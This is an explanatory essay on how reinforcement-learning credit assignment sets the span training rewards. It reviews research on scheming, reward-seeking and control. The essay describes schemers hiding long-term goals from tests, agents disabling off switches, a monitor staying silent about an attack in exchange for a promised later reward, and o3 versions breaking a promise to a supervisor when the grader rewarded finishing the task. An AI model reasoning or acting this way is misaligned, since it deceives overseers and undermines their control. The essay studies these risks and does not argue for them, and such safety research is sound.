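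Smaller units raise the same issue. Carlsmith mentions a hypothetical example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, in which people reward an agent for each sentence according to how useful it is. Carlsmith notes that it depends on the details whether training would push the agent to write a less useful sentence now for the sake of better ones later. The deciding detail is again whether the algorithm credits a sentence with the rewards for later ones.

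Credit for a whole task is imprecise because every reply in a successful conversation gets it, even those that made no difference. In the restaurant example, suppose the model asks in half the runs and guesses in the other half, and the algorithm uses only the final score. The average score is 0.7, so every token in a run where the model asks gets +0.2, even a remark about the weather. Such remarks should occur equally often in both kinds of run, so their credit cancels on average, while the credit for asking does not. Longer tasks contain more of these irrelevant choices, so the algorithm needs more runs to distinguish them from the choices that mattered.

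### Credit across several contexts

Some tasks involve more text than fits in a context window. Once text has left the window, the model can no longer attend to it, so gradients cannot flow back into the hidden states for that text. The model has to write down anything it carries over, for instance in notes. Training can still reward good notes, but only if the algorithm credits them for a result in a later context.

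MemAgent is a 2025 method for training models to read long documents. The model reads the document in pieces. After each piece it rewrites a short memory, and the next context contains only that memory, the question and the next piece. At the end, the model answers the question from its memory. Training scores the answer and assigns that score to all the contexts that led to it.

Suppose a document has three pieces, and the question depends on a date in the first. The model answers correctly 80% of the time if its memory contains the date and 30% of the time if it does not. If half the runs keep the date, the average reward is 0.55. Runs that keep it average 0.25 above this, and runs that drop it average 0.25 below. Applying these differences to the first context makes the model more likely to write the date down. If the algorithm applied them only to the last context, it would train the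 model to answer from whatever memory it had, but not to write a better one.

In a training log, these contexts could look like three separate conversations, each with its own prompt and output. Calling each one an episode would underestimate the period that training pressures the model to optimise, because training credits the first memory for an answer given two contexts later.

The same reasoning applies to agents that summarise their own history. During a long programming task, an agent may write a summary when its context window is nearly full, clear the window and continue from the summary. If developers reward every stretch of the work according to the final test result, training reinforces summaries that help the agent pass the test. The period that training pressures the agent to optimise then covers the whole task, even if the agent clears its window many times. If developers instead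 score each summary for accuracy when the agent writes it, the summary gets no credit for later success, and training may favour complete summaries over useful ones.

Developers can also reward memory across separate tasks without updating the model. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) had GPT-5 write programs that decide what an agent should store and retrieve. The agent, which used GPT-5-nano with fixed parameters, played one set of text-based games to fill its memory, then played another set. Only success on the second set counted. They describe the goal of the first phase as collecting knowledge for later use, "not task success".

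This is an outer loop over whole memory designs. During the search, Xiong and colleagues kept the memory fixed throughout the second set, so a design got credit for what it stored in the first set but not for being able to keep learning in the second. The search changes only the memory program, so it puts no pressure on GPT-5-nano itself to give up reward in one game to gain more in another.

A chatbot that keeps notes about its users might write a note that proves useful in a conversation the following week. Training credits the note for that later benefit only if the algorithm sums reward over several conversations, as some methods do for repeated attempts at a task.

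The table lists the units with the periods that result, assuming no outer loop except in the last row.

| Unit | What gets credit for what | Resulting period |
|---|---|---|
| Next token in pretraining, as a prediction | The prediction, for its accuracy on that token | One token |
| Next token in pretraining, as internal computation | The computation, for that token and later ones that can read it | To the end of the document or training sequence |
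| Reply with its own score | All its tokens, for that score | To the end of the reply, or longer if the score reflects later events |
| Reply within a task | All its tokens, for later scores or the final result | To the end of the task, subject to discounting |
| Context window, with the result credited only to the last one | The last context, for the final result | Within the last context; earlier notes get no credit |
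| Context window, with the result credited to all | Every memory or summary, for the final result | To the end of the task, across all its contexts |
| Conversation scored separately | Replies and notes, for that conversation's score | At most to the end of the conversation |
| Memory design chosen by later success | The design, for success on a later set of tasks | Both sets of tasks, for the design but not the model |

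## How to find out which period training pressures

Carlsmith recommends first looking closely at the details of a training process, then running experiments. The first step should in theory reveal "many if not all of the incentives at stake", but someone who reads the code can overlook a link outside it, such as a customer's memory of last week's conversation. An experiment can detect that link, but it may miss an incentive that the learner lacks the ability to act on.

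### Reading the training process

An auditor can work through four steps:

1. List everything that goes into an update. This includes the reward, the baseline, any estimates of later reward, and the rule for choosing which examples to train on.
2. List everything that persists from one unit to the next, such as files, notes, users and other learning agents.
3. List every choice among models or settings, whether a program or a person makes it, and what the choice depends on.
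4. Trace each path from an action to a later reward, and check whether an update or a choice among models credits that reward to the action.

A path that nothing credits puts no pressure on the model.

The first list is often longer than you would expect from the reward's name. In *MAGE*, for example, the model gains 10 points for success and loses 10 for failure, but it also loses half a point for invalid actions and up to 1 point for long responses. A model that wrote at length in one episode to prepare for the next could lose points immediately. If the reward includes an overseer's approval, as in the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the auditor also has to find out whether the overseer sees any later results before giving approval.

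For the last step, a natural question is which way a single update pushes on average. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls this the update incentive and distinguishes it from the convergence incentive, which concerns the behaviour that training settles on. The paper's method is meant to avoid teaching agents to tamper with their own feedback, even when they are able to. The agent draws two actions from its policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. Tampering then raises the feedback on whichever action the agent asked about. If it raises all feedback equally, the effect cancels in the average policy-gradient update, just as the gift did in the giving game.

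Uesato and colleagues had to correct Q-learning for how often the agent asked about each action, because training could otherwise converge to tampering. Q-learning's averages caused a similar problem in the cooperation game. An auditor therefore has to work out what behaviour a long series of updates produces when an algorithm keeps running averages.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal method for tracing paths. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, utility nodes stand for what the agent should maximise, and the remaining nodes stand for other features of the world. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a feature if the agent's decision can change its expected utility by influencing that feature. The paper proves that a diagram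 with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision, through the feature, to a utility node.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that is rewarded when users click. The posts it chooses affect clicks directly, but they also affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so the recommender may gain by changing opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. This removes the path through opinions only if the model predicts what users would click had the posts they have since read not affected them.

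A diagram of the environment shows which incentives are present, but the learning algorithm may hide them. In the cooperation game, arrows run from Monday's choice to Tuesday's starting state, and from there to Tuesday's reward. The arrows are the same for plain REINFORCE, which learns to defect, and for population-based training, which often produces cooperation. Krueger and colleagues give a more familiar example. A model would score better if it fitted the answers in its test set, but developers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test set away from the model.

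Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, draw the structure that an algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure of the environment. They consider agents whose actions someone else can override, such as a self-driving car with a supervisor. Methods that compare whole policies by total reward give the agent an incentive to prevent overrides, for instance by disabling an off switch. Q-learning instead leads to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. The result of Sarsa, a related algorithm, depends on which next action its update uses. If the update uses the action that the policy chose, the agent learns to ignore overrides. If it uses the action that the agent actually carried out, the agent has an incentive to steer towards situations with fewer overrides.

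An auditor can use the same approach to find the period. For REINFORCE with γ at 0, each day's choice gets its own diagram, with that day's reward as the only utility node. In Monday's diagram, Tuesday's reward is an ordinary feature of the world, so no path leads from Monday's choice through Tuesday's state to utility. For an outer loop, the decision is which model to keep, and the utility is whatever is measured to compare the models.

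Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in a later post that a diagram which treats a whole policy as one decision doesn't show which action an incentive belongs to. Analysing one action and holding everything else fixed does show this, but the analysis can fail if something else adapts. In their example, an agent learns from a critic's scores. The diagram has no path from the agent's action through the later state to the score, but the critic learns to predict actual reward, so the agent behaves as if it were trying to control the later state. An auditor who looked only for direct paths would miss the pressure that comes from estimates of later reward.

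The diagrams also show only whether one thing affects another, not how much. The path from giving to the next day's reward looks the same whether a gift is worth 1,000 points or a tenth of a point. If the auditor doesn't know about a causal link, its arrow will be missing.

### A worked audit

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to answer support questions, and calls each chat an episode. At the end of each chat, the customer rates the chat from 0 to 1. The agent can write a note about the customer's set-up, which it will see at the start of that customer's next chat. Writing the note keeps the customer waiting, which lowers the current rating by 0.02 on average. Having the note raises the next rating by 0.1, because the customer doesn't have to explain the set-up again.

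Each night, the company updates the agent with a policy gradient. Every action in a chat gets credit equal to that chat's rating minus the average rating of the day's 1,000 chats. The company also runs several versions of the agent, each with its own customers. Every month it keeps the version whose customers are most likely to renew their subscriptions.

**The nightly updates.** Let p be the probability that the agent writes a note, and q the fraction of today's customers who already have one. If a chat without notes gets 0.7 on average, the expected rating is

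0.7 + 0.1q − 0.02p

Today's choices can't change the notes that today's customers arrived with, so the update treats q as fixed. The slope in p is −0.02, so training makes notes slightly less common. If every customer came back and the agent kept the same habits, q would eventually equal p and the slope would be +0.08. As in the giving game, the nightly updates leave out the later benefit. They still teach the agent to use the notes it finds, because using a note raises the rating of the same chat.

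The other items on the first list change little:

- **The baseline.** If a customer comes back on the same day, the note raises one of the day's 1,000 ratings by 0.1, and so raises the average by 0.0001. This counts against the chat in which the agent wrote the note, but it is too small to matter. If the baseline were instead the average of that customer's own two chats, it would rise by 0.05, which is more than the note's immediate cost.
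- **Estimates of later reward.** There are none. A critic that learned to predict customers' future ratings could change the result, if the update counted its prediction for the end of the chat.
- **The choice of data.** Some customers leave without giving a rating, and the company drops their chats. A dropped chat has the same effect as an average rating, so an agent that expects a poor rating gains if the customer leaves without giving one. This is a problem within a chat and does not lengthen the period.
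- **The time of the rating.** If customers could wait until the evening to rate a morning chat, their ratings might reflect whether the solution still worked. The period would then extend to the evening.

**The monthly choice.** Suppose one version writes notes in 90% of chats and another in 10%. Each customer has four chats a month, starts the month without a note, and benefits from a note only in the next chat. Suppose also that 80% of customers renew when their average rating is 0.7, and that each extra 0.01 raises the renewal rate by half a percentage point.

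| | Writes notes in 90% of chats | Writes notes in 10% of chats |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating over the month | 0.750 | 0.706 |
| Customers who renew | 82.5% | 80.3% |

The company is therefore more likely to keep the version that writes more notes. That version would win about 81% of the time with 500 customers per version, and almost always with 10,000.

The nightly updates therefore pressure the agent to optimise only up to the end of a chat, while the monthly choice rewards effects over up to a month. The period could be longer if a surviving version keeps its own customers and notes, because a benefit that arrives next month can then help it win the next comparison too. If the company instead reassigns customers at random each month and gives every version the same notes, that benefit helps all the versions equally.

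Examining the training process shows the direction of each pressure, but not always which pressure is stronger. Suppose the agent's tendency to write notes depended on a single parameter, as in the cooperation game, with a learning rate of 1 and one averaged update a night. Thirty nights would then lower the probability of writing a note only from 90% to about 89.5%, and the monthly choice could easily offset this. In a real network, the nightly effect could be much larger.

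Helpful notes are a harmless result, but the monthly choice would also favour a version that talked customers out of cancelling or hid the cancellation instructions. An auditor who checked only the nightly code would miss this pressure.

### Planting a trade between units

The most direct experiment is to add a choice that lowers the agent's score by a known amount in one unit and raises it by a larger known amount in another, then see whether training makes the agent choose it more often. The support company could train a copy of its agent on simulated customers who score a chat 0.1 lower if the agent asks an extra question, but score the next chat 0.5 higher because of it.

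Varying the trade can also show how much weight training gives to later reward. Suppose that in the giving game, a gift of G points arrives k days after the agent gives up its point. Under an algorithm that discounts by γ, giving pays if

γᵏG > 1

If gifts arrive the next day and agents start to give only when G is above 4, γ is about 0.25. If G is 10 and γ is 0.9, agents should learn to give when the delay is 21 days but not when it is 22. The pressure is weak near this threshold, so finding it exactly would take many long runs.

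A single result can be hard to interpret, so Krueger and colleagues varied β, the amount by which cooperating changes the same day's reward.

| β | A learner that counts only today's reward should | A learner that gives tomorrow's reward equal weight should |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | defect | cooperate |
| 0 | have no preference | cooperate |
| +1/2 | cooperate | cooperate |

The positive value tests whether the learner can learn the game at all. If it defects even when cooperating increases its immediate reward, its defection at −1/2 isn't evidence about the period. At 0, immediate reward doesn't favour defection, so even slight pressure from later reward could show up. But a myopic learner could end up cooperating or defecting by chance, so the experimenter has to look for a tendency across many runs. Cooperation at −1/2 is the clearest sign of pressure from later reward, because that pressure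 must have been strong enough to overcome an immediate loss.

With a large model, it would help to add a run in which the later reward arrives equally often whatever the model does. If the model still gives up immediate reward more often as training goes on, the later reward can't be the reason. Another run could use an algorithm that explicitly counts the later reward, such as LaMer, which Jiang and colleagues tested. If the model doesn't learn to trade immediate reward for later reward even then, its failure to learn this under the original algorithm is uninformative.

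*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* shows why a matched comparison matters. Its simulated purchasing desk runs for 90 days under conditions that look identical to the agent on the first day. In one condition, customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks, which doesn't happen in the normal condition. Between days 14 and 88, Claude Fable 5.1 raised the share of customers' orders that it protected against shortages by 13 percentage points in the first condition and by 26 points in the normal one. Without the normal condition for comparison, the 13-point rise could look like learning from the consequences. Across nine models, the average difference between the conditions was only 1.5 points, and no model's difference was clearly above zero.

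In the same simulation, capable models often missed a worthwhile trade. In 69 of the 323 runs where customers reacted to shortages, models wrote down the connection between falling orders and their own short deliveries. In only 12 of those 69 did they also extend protection to all customers within three days of writing it. These runs did not update the models, so they measure ability rather than training pressure.

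The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, with an algorithm that did count later results. Each simulated morning starts a new conversation, but training credited the model's actions over the last 5 to 30 mornings with the final result, which counted as a success if the profit beat that of an earlier run. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model reversed its protection of customers about once per run, compared with nearly six times for the untrained model. Its average profit was $1,489 higher, but the standard error was $1,133, so the difference could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at profit might have wrongly concluded that training ignored later results.

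Even the form of a model's memory can affect its results. Jiang and colleagues trained models on the puzzle Sokoban, assigning credit across attempts in the same way but giving the models different records of earlier attempts. Models that could read only their own reflections solved 56% of puzzles within three attempts, compared with 35% for models that could read only their earlier moves.

The cooperation game largely avoids these problems, because its agent has only one parameter and two possible actions.

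### Context swapping

When a test reveals unwanted pressure, developers can change the algorithm or the reset. Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues propose, leaves both as they are. They train N learners in N copies of the environment, and move every learner to the next copy after each step. At step t, learner i is in copy

(i + t) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With three learners, learner 1 starts in copy 1, moves to copy 2, then to copy 0, and then returns to copy 1.

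Suppose learner 1 cooperates on the first day. The next day it moves to copy 2, and learner 0 moves into copy 1 and collects the extra point. Learner 1 has given up half a point to help a competitor. If N is larger than the number of steps between comparisons, no learner visits the same copy twice before the outer loop compares them.

Swapping copies can have a large effect on selection. In the earlier example of 100 agents, one round of population-based training raised the number of mostly cooperative agents from 50 to about 61. If the agents swap copies, with cooperative and defecting agents scattered at random, a cooperative agent is no more likely than a defecting one to start on a good day. About 18 of the best 20 agents would then mostly defect, and about 18 of the worst 20 would mostly cooperate, so the number of mostly cooperative agents would fall from 50 to about 34.

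Swapping also breaks the correlation that misled Q-learning, because an agent's own habits no longer determine which days are good. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating with swapping, compared with 10 of 30 without it. Swapping also brought population-based training close to the level of the plain learners in both the cooperation game and the prediction test.

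The exception was with only 10 learners and a comparison after every step, when agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. One possible reason is that each comparison replaces two of the ten agents with copies of others, so most of the group may soon descend from one agent. A cooperating agent would then often be helping a copy of itself, and selection would have few differences to act on.

Context swapping failed in the simulated news recommender. When combined with population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how much the users changed. On its own, it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit this environment, because the audiences become less alike over time and a recommender that has adapted to one may do badly with the next.

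How long the effects last may also matter. With 20 recommenders and a comparison every 10 steps, no recommender could return to an audience before the next comparison. But one that survived two comparisons would return after 20 steps, and its earlier choices might still be affecting the audience. In the cooperation game, by contrast, the benefit lasts only one day.

The support company could swap contexts by sending each customer's next chat to a different version of the agent, with the versions sharing notes. The monthly choice would then largely stop rewarding attempts to influence customers over several chats. It would also stop rewarding helpful notes, so the company would need another way to encourage them.

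### From small learners to large models

A small learner that fails a test is enough to refute a general claim. The cooperative Q-learning agents, for example, refuted the claim that setting γ to 0 makes a learner myopic. Some reasoning from small learners also applies at any size, such as the argument about plain policy gradients, which does not depend on how many parameters the policy has.

A pass is harder to generalise because it covers only the features in the test. The agent in the cooperation game has no memory, no critic and no shared baseline, and any of these can matter in a large model's training. A better test would keep the real training code, including its rules for filtering data and choosing versions, and simplify only the environment.

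Findings from simple tests also don't always carry over to other settings. The effect of population-based training appeared again in the news recommender, but the benefit of context swapping did not.

Tracking how a language model's behaviour changes during training can separate the effect of training from habits the model already had. But the model might also begin to cooperate because other tasks in the same training run reward patience, even if no update credited cooperation with the later reward. Comparing runs with and without the link between cooperation and the later reward would help to separate these two causes.

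Evan Hubinger has written code to replicate parts of the cooperation experiments. In newer experiments with language models, Jiang and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues changed how much later reward the algorithm counted, and the models' behaviour changed with it. This suggests that the period matters for language models as well as for simple agents. But neither these experiments nor the purchasing simulation gave a language model the chance to give up reward in one unit to gain reward in another when the algorithm was meant to keep the two separate.

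## What the training period says about a model's goals

Even if an auditor correctly finds that training rewards an agent's actions only for their effects over the next ten minutes, the agent could have a goal that concerns events years ahead, like the model in the coin task whose goal is to get coins for ever. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the goals consistent with the training rewards the training-compatible goal set. They assume that the trained agent learns a goal from this set, but the rewards alone don't determine which one.

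Knowing the period is still useful, because we can then tell which sacrifices training rewards and which it penalises. Carlsmith uses this distinction to define scheming.

### What counts as scheming

In Carlsmith's terms, a model plays the training game if it understands its training and deliberately aims for high reward on the episode. Some such models would want reward for its own sake, but a schemer performs well now so that it or other AIs will have power later. Carlsmith contrasts this with a model that performs well so that its developers will get raises. That model also has a goal beyond the episode, but it isn't seeking power for AIs, so he doesn't count it as a schemer.

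A model's goal extends "beyond the episode" only if it extends beyond the incentivized episode. Suppose a model deliberately loses the first game of a ten-game match to learn how its opponent plays, then wins the other nine. If the designers call each game an episode, the model seems to have a goal that extends past the episode. But if the algorithm credits each move with the result of the whole match, training rewarded the early loss, and the model need not care about anything after the match. If the algorithm credits each move only with that game's result, the loss needs another explanation, such as an outer loop or a goal that the updates did not reward.

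A competent schemer might never deliberately lose a game during training, because a loss could lead to an update that changed its goals. Deliberate losses are therefore a poor sign of scheming, and consistently good play doesn't rule it out.

### Non-myopia that training does not reward

Evan Hubinger's two kinds of non-myopia correspond to the two explanations of the lost game. If developers use population-based training and the model learns to sacrifice one episode for another, Hubinger calls the result a failure of outer alignment, because the process rewarded something the developers did not want. If the model learns this through ordinary updates without an outer loop, he calls it a failure of inner alignment, because the model's goal differs from what training rewarded.

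Hubinger finds the inner failure quite plausible. Learning methods have inductive biases, meaning they favour some solutions over others that perform equally well, and models that care about later episodes may be simpler or easier to find. An audit of how an algorithm assigns credit can detect the outer failure but not the inner one.

Wei Dai initially doubted that gradient descent would leave such a model unchanged. He argued that some of the model's parameters would probably control how far ahead it looks, and that the updates would keep adjusting them until it cared only about the current episode. Hubinger replied that in ordinary reinforcement learning the discount factor applies to steps within an episode and has no equivalent between episodes. If the boundary is messy, as it is when a model acts in the real world, he thought the model would naturally generalise by discounting at the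 same rate past the boundary. Wei Dai then asked why developers couldn't also set the discount factor within the episode to zero.

Whether the updates make a model care less about later episodes depends on the choices it faces. In the game of giving and taking, they do so only if gifts remain after the reset, and only until the model stops giving. Wei Dai's argument therefore works best when caring about later episodes often reduces reward. Carlsmith adds that it may do so even without an explicit trade-off, since the model wastes effort on consequences that the updates don't reflect.

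### Two routes to a beyond-episode goal

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could develop a long-term goal that leads it to scheme. In what he takes to be the more common account, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to the training game. Before it knows that other episodes exist, a model might come to want coins for ever, because that goal works as well as a shorter-term one. Once it understands its training, it realises that updates could change what it wants and starts performing well to protect its goal. The goal could also arise later. Carlsmith imagines a scientist AI that already understands its training, and whose goals keep changing until it wants to learn as much about the universe as it can, at which point it begins to scheme.

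On the other route, gradient descent gives the model a long-term goal because the goal makes it play the training game. Suppose a model that understands its training wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, and acting on this sometimes lowers its reward. Gradient descent could make it want what the developers want, or make it want reward. But it could also make the model want to satisfy its curiosity far into the future, which would give it a reason to perform well in training now.

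This second change would have to happen in small steps, each of which increased reward. A model whose curiosity extends slightly further into the future may gain nothing from scheming, especially if it still can't escape modification in that time. Carlsmith compares this to making tiny changes to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to make him care chiefly about the distant future. He doubts that small enough changes could do it, but he doesn't rule it out, because people's intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. For example, some people have wrongly claimed that eyes could not have evolved.

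If goals that motivate scheming are rare, how reassuring that is also depends on how a model's long-term goals arise. If long-term goals arise by accident, few of them may motivate scheming. If gradient descent favours whatever goal improves performance, it might find even a rare goal that motivates scheming, but it might equally find a harmless one, such as wanting its developers to get raises.

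For goals that arise by accident, Carlsmith sees considerations on both sides. Goals don't normally come with time limits. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care whether somebody solves it afterwards. A model may also measure time in actions rather than minutes. If training allows it 100 clicks for a task, it might learn to care about what happens within 100 clicks, which could take a minute or a week with real users.

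Training penalises a model if a long-term goal leads it to give up reward. Carlsmith's example is a model that spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century. Developers can look for such tendencies by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and penalising it if it accepts.

Planting a trade between episodes works best as a test of a model's goals before the model understands its training. Afterwards, a schemer might refuse the trade to hide its goal. When developers run this test on a capable model, a refusal could therefore mean either that the model doesn't care about later coins or that it is protecting its chance to get many more of them.

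Some people have long-term goals that no selection process directly rewarded. They try to affect what happens a trillion years from now, though evolution has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected anyone for effects that distant. In Carlsmith's account, evolution gave people a tangle of impulses and habits, and some of them reflected on these and concluded that what they really wanted lay in the very distant future. An AI might develop long-term goals in the same way when it tries to make its own goals coherent.

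He advises against relying much on this comparison. Many people never reflect in this way and still do other demanding mental work well, so capable AIs may not need to do it either. People who do reflect often keep pursuing short-term goals. The human case shows that long-term goals are possible, but it is weak evidence of how often training would produce them.

### Whether longer episodes raise the risk

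Training penalises a model that gives up reward within an episode for something after it ends, however long the episode is. Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because a model trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and understands them better. If scheming requires many such habits as well as a suitable goal, this model will already have more of them.

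Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model which cares about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one which cares about the next five minutes. He doesn't know how to justify it. The argument that an unlimited goal is simpler than a limited one would apply equally to both models, and he sees no clear reason to think that "five minutes" is a simpler limit than "a month".

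Short episodes don't remove the concern if developers use them to teach long-term goals, as in the example of a company's long-term profit. This also trains the model to think about the distant future, and here the length of the episode doesn't limit how far ahead it looks. Because developers can miss problems that real results would reveal, a model could get the same approval with any of several long-term goals, including some that would lead it to scheme.

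If episodes last a month, even a model that wants only reward on the episode could get more of it by seizing control of the reward process, so Carlsmith expects such a model to look more like a schemer.

### A button that costs the next episode

Even a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode might act as if it cared about other episodes. Xu and Hubinger (2021) illustrate this in *Open Problems with Myopia* with an agent that can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives it 1 point in the current episode but takes 10 points from the agent in the next. They want agents that reliably press, because refraining gives up reward now for more later, and they see deceiving the developers as a similar trade.

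The agent's reward depends on its own choice and on what its predecessor did:

| | Press | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor refrained | +1 | 0 |
| Predecessor pressed | −9 | −10 |

Pressing earns 1 point more in both rows, but an agent that ignores later episodes may still refrain if it believes that its predecessor reasoned as it does. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it gets 0. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets −9. This reasoning, called superrationality, favours refraining even though the agent doesn't care what its successor gets.

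The original is confusingly worded here. It says that agents which never sacrifice current utility for later utility might accept this reasoning "and press the button", when the argument requires them to refrain. It also says that refraining would give the agent +9, but this is the difference between 0 and −9, and the agent never receives 9 points.

The predecessor doesn't have to be an exact copy. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability s that its predecessor made the same choice. Its expected reward is then

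- 1 − 10s for pressing
- −10(1 − s) for refraining

Refraining has the higher expected reward if s is above 0.55. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's would therefore refrain if it thinks the two choices are only slightly more likely than not to match. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would press, whatever s is.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect. In another version, pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it is past step 1,000 with probability p, pressing changes its own expected reward by 1 − 10p, so it should refrain if p is above 0.1. Xu and Hubinger suggest that a model unsure whether it is in training or in use might deceive its developers for a similar reason.

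A later comment under *Open Problems with Myopia* questions whether training would produce agents that reason superrationally. The commenter expects policy gradients to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in dilemmas like this one, here by pressing. As in the cooperation game, a policy gradient that counts only the current episode treats the predecessor's choice as fixed. An agent would therefore lose a point each time it refrained on superrational grounds, and the updates would make refraining less common.

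The commenter adds two conditions. Training must include situations similar enough to those the model will face, and must not select among whole policies, as population-based training does. If no training task resembled the button, the updates would not affect how the model reasoned about it.

Training offers less protection against the argument from uncertainty. If a tenth of training took place after step 1,000 and the agent couldn't tell which step it was on, the average update would favour neither pressing nor refraining. If more than a tenth did, the average update would favour refraining. An agent that estimated its position correctly would reach the same conclusion, so the updates would not correct its reasoning. This fits the commenter's guess that selection against such reasoning is weak or absent. The danger would come after training, if the deployed model applied the same reasoning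 to possibilities that training never included.

### Models that seek reward, return or selection

Recent work has paid more attention to what "caring about reward" could mean. Redwood Research uses the term fitness-seeker for a model that wants to do well in the process that selects its behaviour. It might want high reward on the episode, but it could also want something narrower or broader:

| What the model wants | What it would ignore |
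|---|---|
| Return on the current action | Reward that the algorithm credits only to other actions |
| Reward on the current episode | Reward in other episodes |
| Influence over how the model behaves in deployment | Reward that doesn't help it to be selected |
| Reward for all copies of the model | Very little, if copies will run for years |

If an episode has a single reward at the end, a model that seeks return on each action behaves like one that seeks reward on the whole episode, so training can't distinguish them. The two models behave differently when each action earns its own reward. For example, under the myopic method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, a model that wanted the most total reward would still write easy tests to help it earn reward for the code, while one that sought return on each action would write whichever tests earned the most reward on their own.

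Redwood Research thinks this narrower goal might be safer, because a model could hardly take over the world with one action and would have to cooperate with itself across several. When taking an early action, it would have to trust itself to reward that action later, after gaining control of the reward. In theory, as with the button, reinforcement learning teaches agents not to return such favours. But returning the favour would require almost no sacrifice by then, so even a slight inclination to do so might be enough. Redwood Research is therefore not very reassured by the difficulty of cooperating.

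Broader goals are also plausible. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, pretraining text often refers to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. A model that begins to seek reward might therefore seek it for every copy with the same parameters. Training would penalise this if copies had opportunities to help one another at their own expense, but according to the post, current training offers few such opportunities.

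The two kinds of reward-seeker also resemble each other closely, so a small update, perhaps only to what the model regards as itself, might turn one into the other. This makes it easier for training to narrow the goal to the current episode, but also for the goal to broaden again once the model is in use. The post's tentative estimates are 55% for reward-seekers that care only about the current episode, 25% for those that care about later episodes and hide it to protect their goal, and 20% for those that care about later episodes and don't hide it. These are one person's guesses about near-future models, assuming the models are one of these three types. The last two estimates add up to a 45% chance that the goal extends past the period that training rewards.

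Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) expects many fitness-seekers to be short-sighted in calendar time, because their performance in training depended only on fairly immediate consequences. But it considers these short-term goals unstable. If one copy adopted an ambitious long-term goal during deployment, it might spread that goal to others through shared notes or further training.

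A fitness-seeker might also respond to rewards from outside its training. Alex Mallen, who wrote both Redwood Research essays, asks about this in the title of a February 2026 LessWrong post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Redwood Research raises the possibility that an AI that had taken control could go back to stored records and reward the models that had helped it.

Suppose a model that monitors another AI earns 1 point for reporting an attack. It estimates that if it stays silent, there is a 1% chance that the attacker will take control and later give it 1,000 points, so staying silent has an expected reward of 10 points. The monitor will report the attack if it counts only the reward it will receive today, but it will stay silent if it counts any reward for its current action, however late that reward arrives. Both goals concern the reward for a single action, and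 training in which every reward arrived within a minute could have produced either one.

We can't tell which of the two monitors we have from how soon rewards arrived in training. Redwood Research suggests that developers might delete the monitor's records, so that nobody could later use them to reward it. It isn't clear how much this would help, because the monitor might expect the attacker to find another way to reward it.

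### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These arguments are mostly theoretical, but researchers have begun to measure whether training makes models seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines how models treat the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed the grader would reward.

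They did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model read that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. Another copy read the reverse. Neither set of documents described how AIs behave. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

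(rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when leadership prefers them)

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. The documents describe two authorities who disagree because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that everyone else shared it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead, which they attribute to that model's weaker training.

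They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during the run when averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and others had read the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

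| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Models that had learned to cheat on tests for reward also gave more weight to the grader. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

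These results are good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader rewarded, but they don't show how far ahead it looked. When the grader rewarded finishing the task, a model would break the promise whether it wanted reward only on the current episode, wanted reward for all its copies, or was scheming to avoid an update. The documents changed the model's beliefs about what earns reward, but not about when the reward arrives or what the model could gain from it later.

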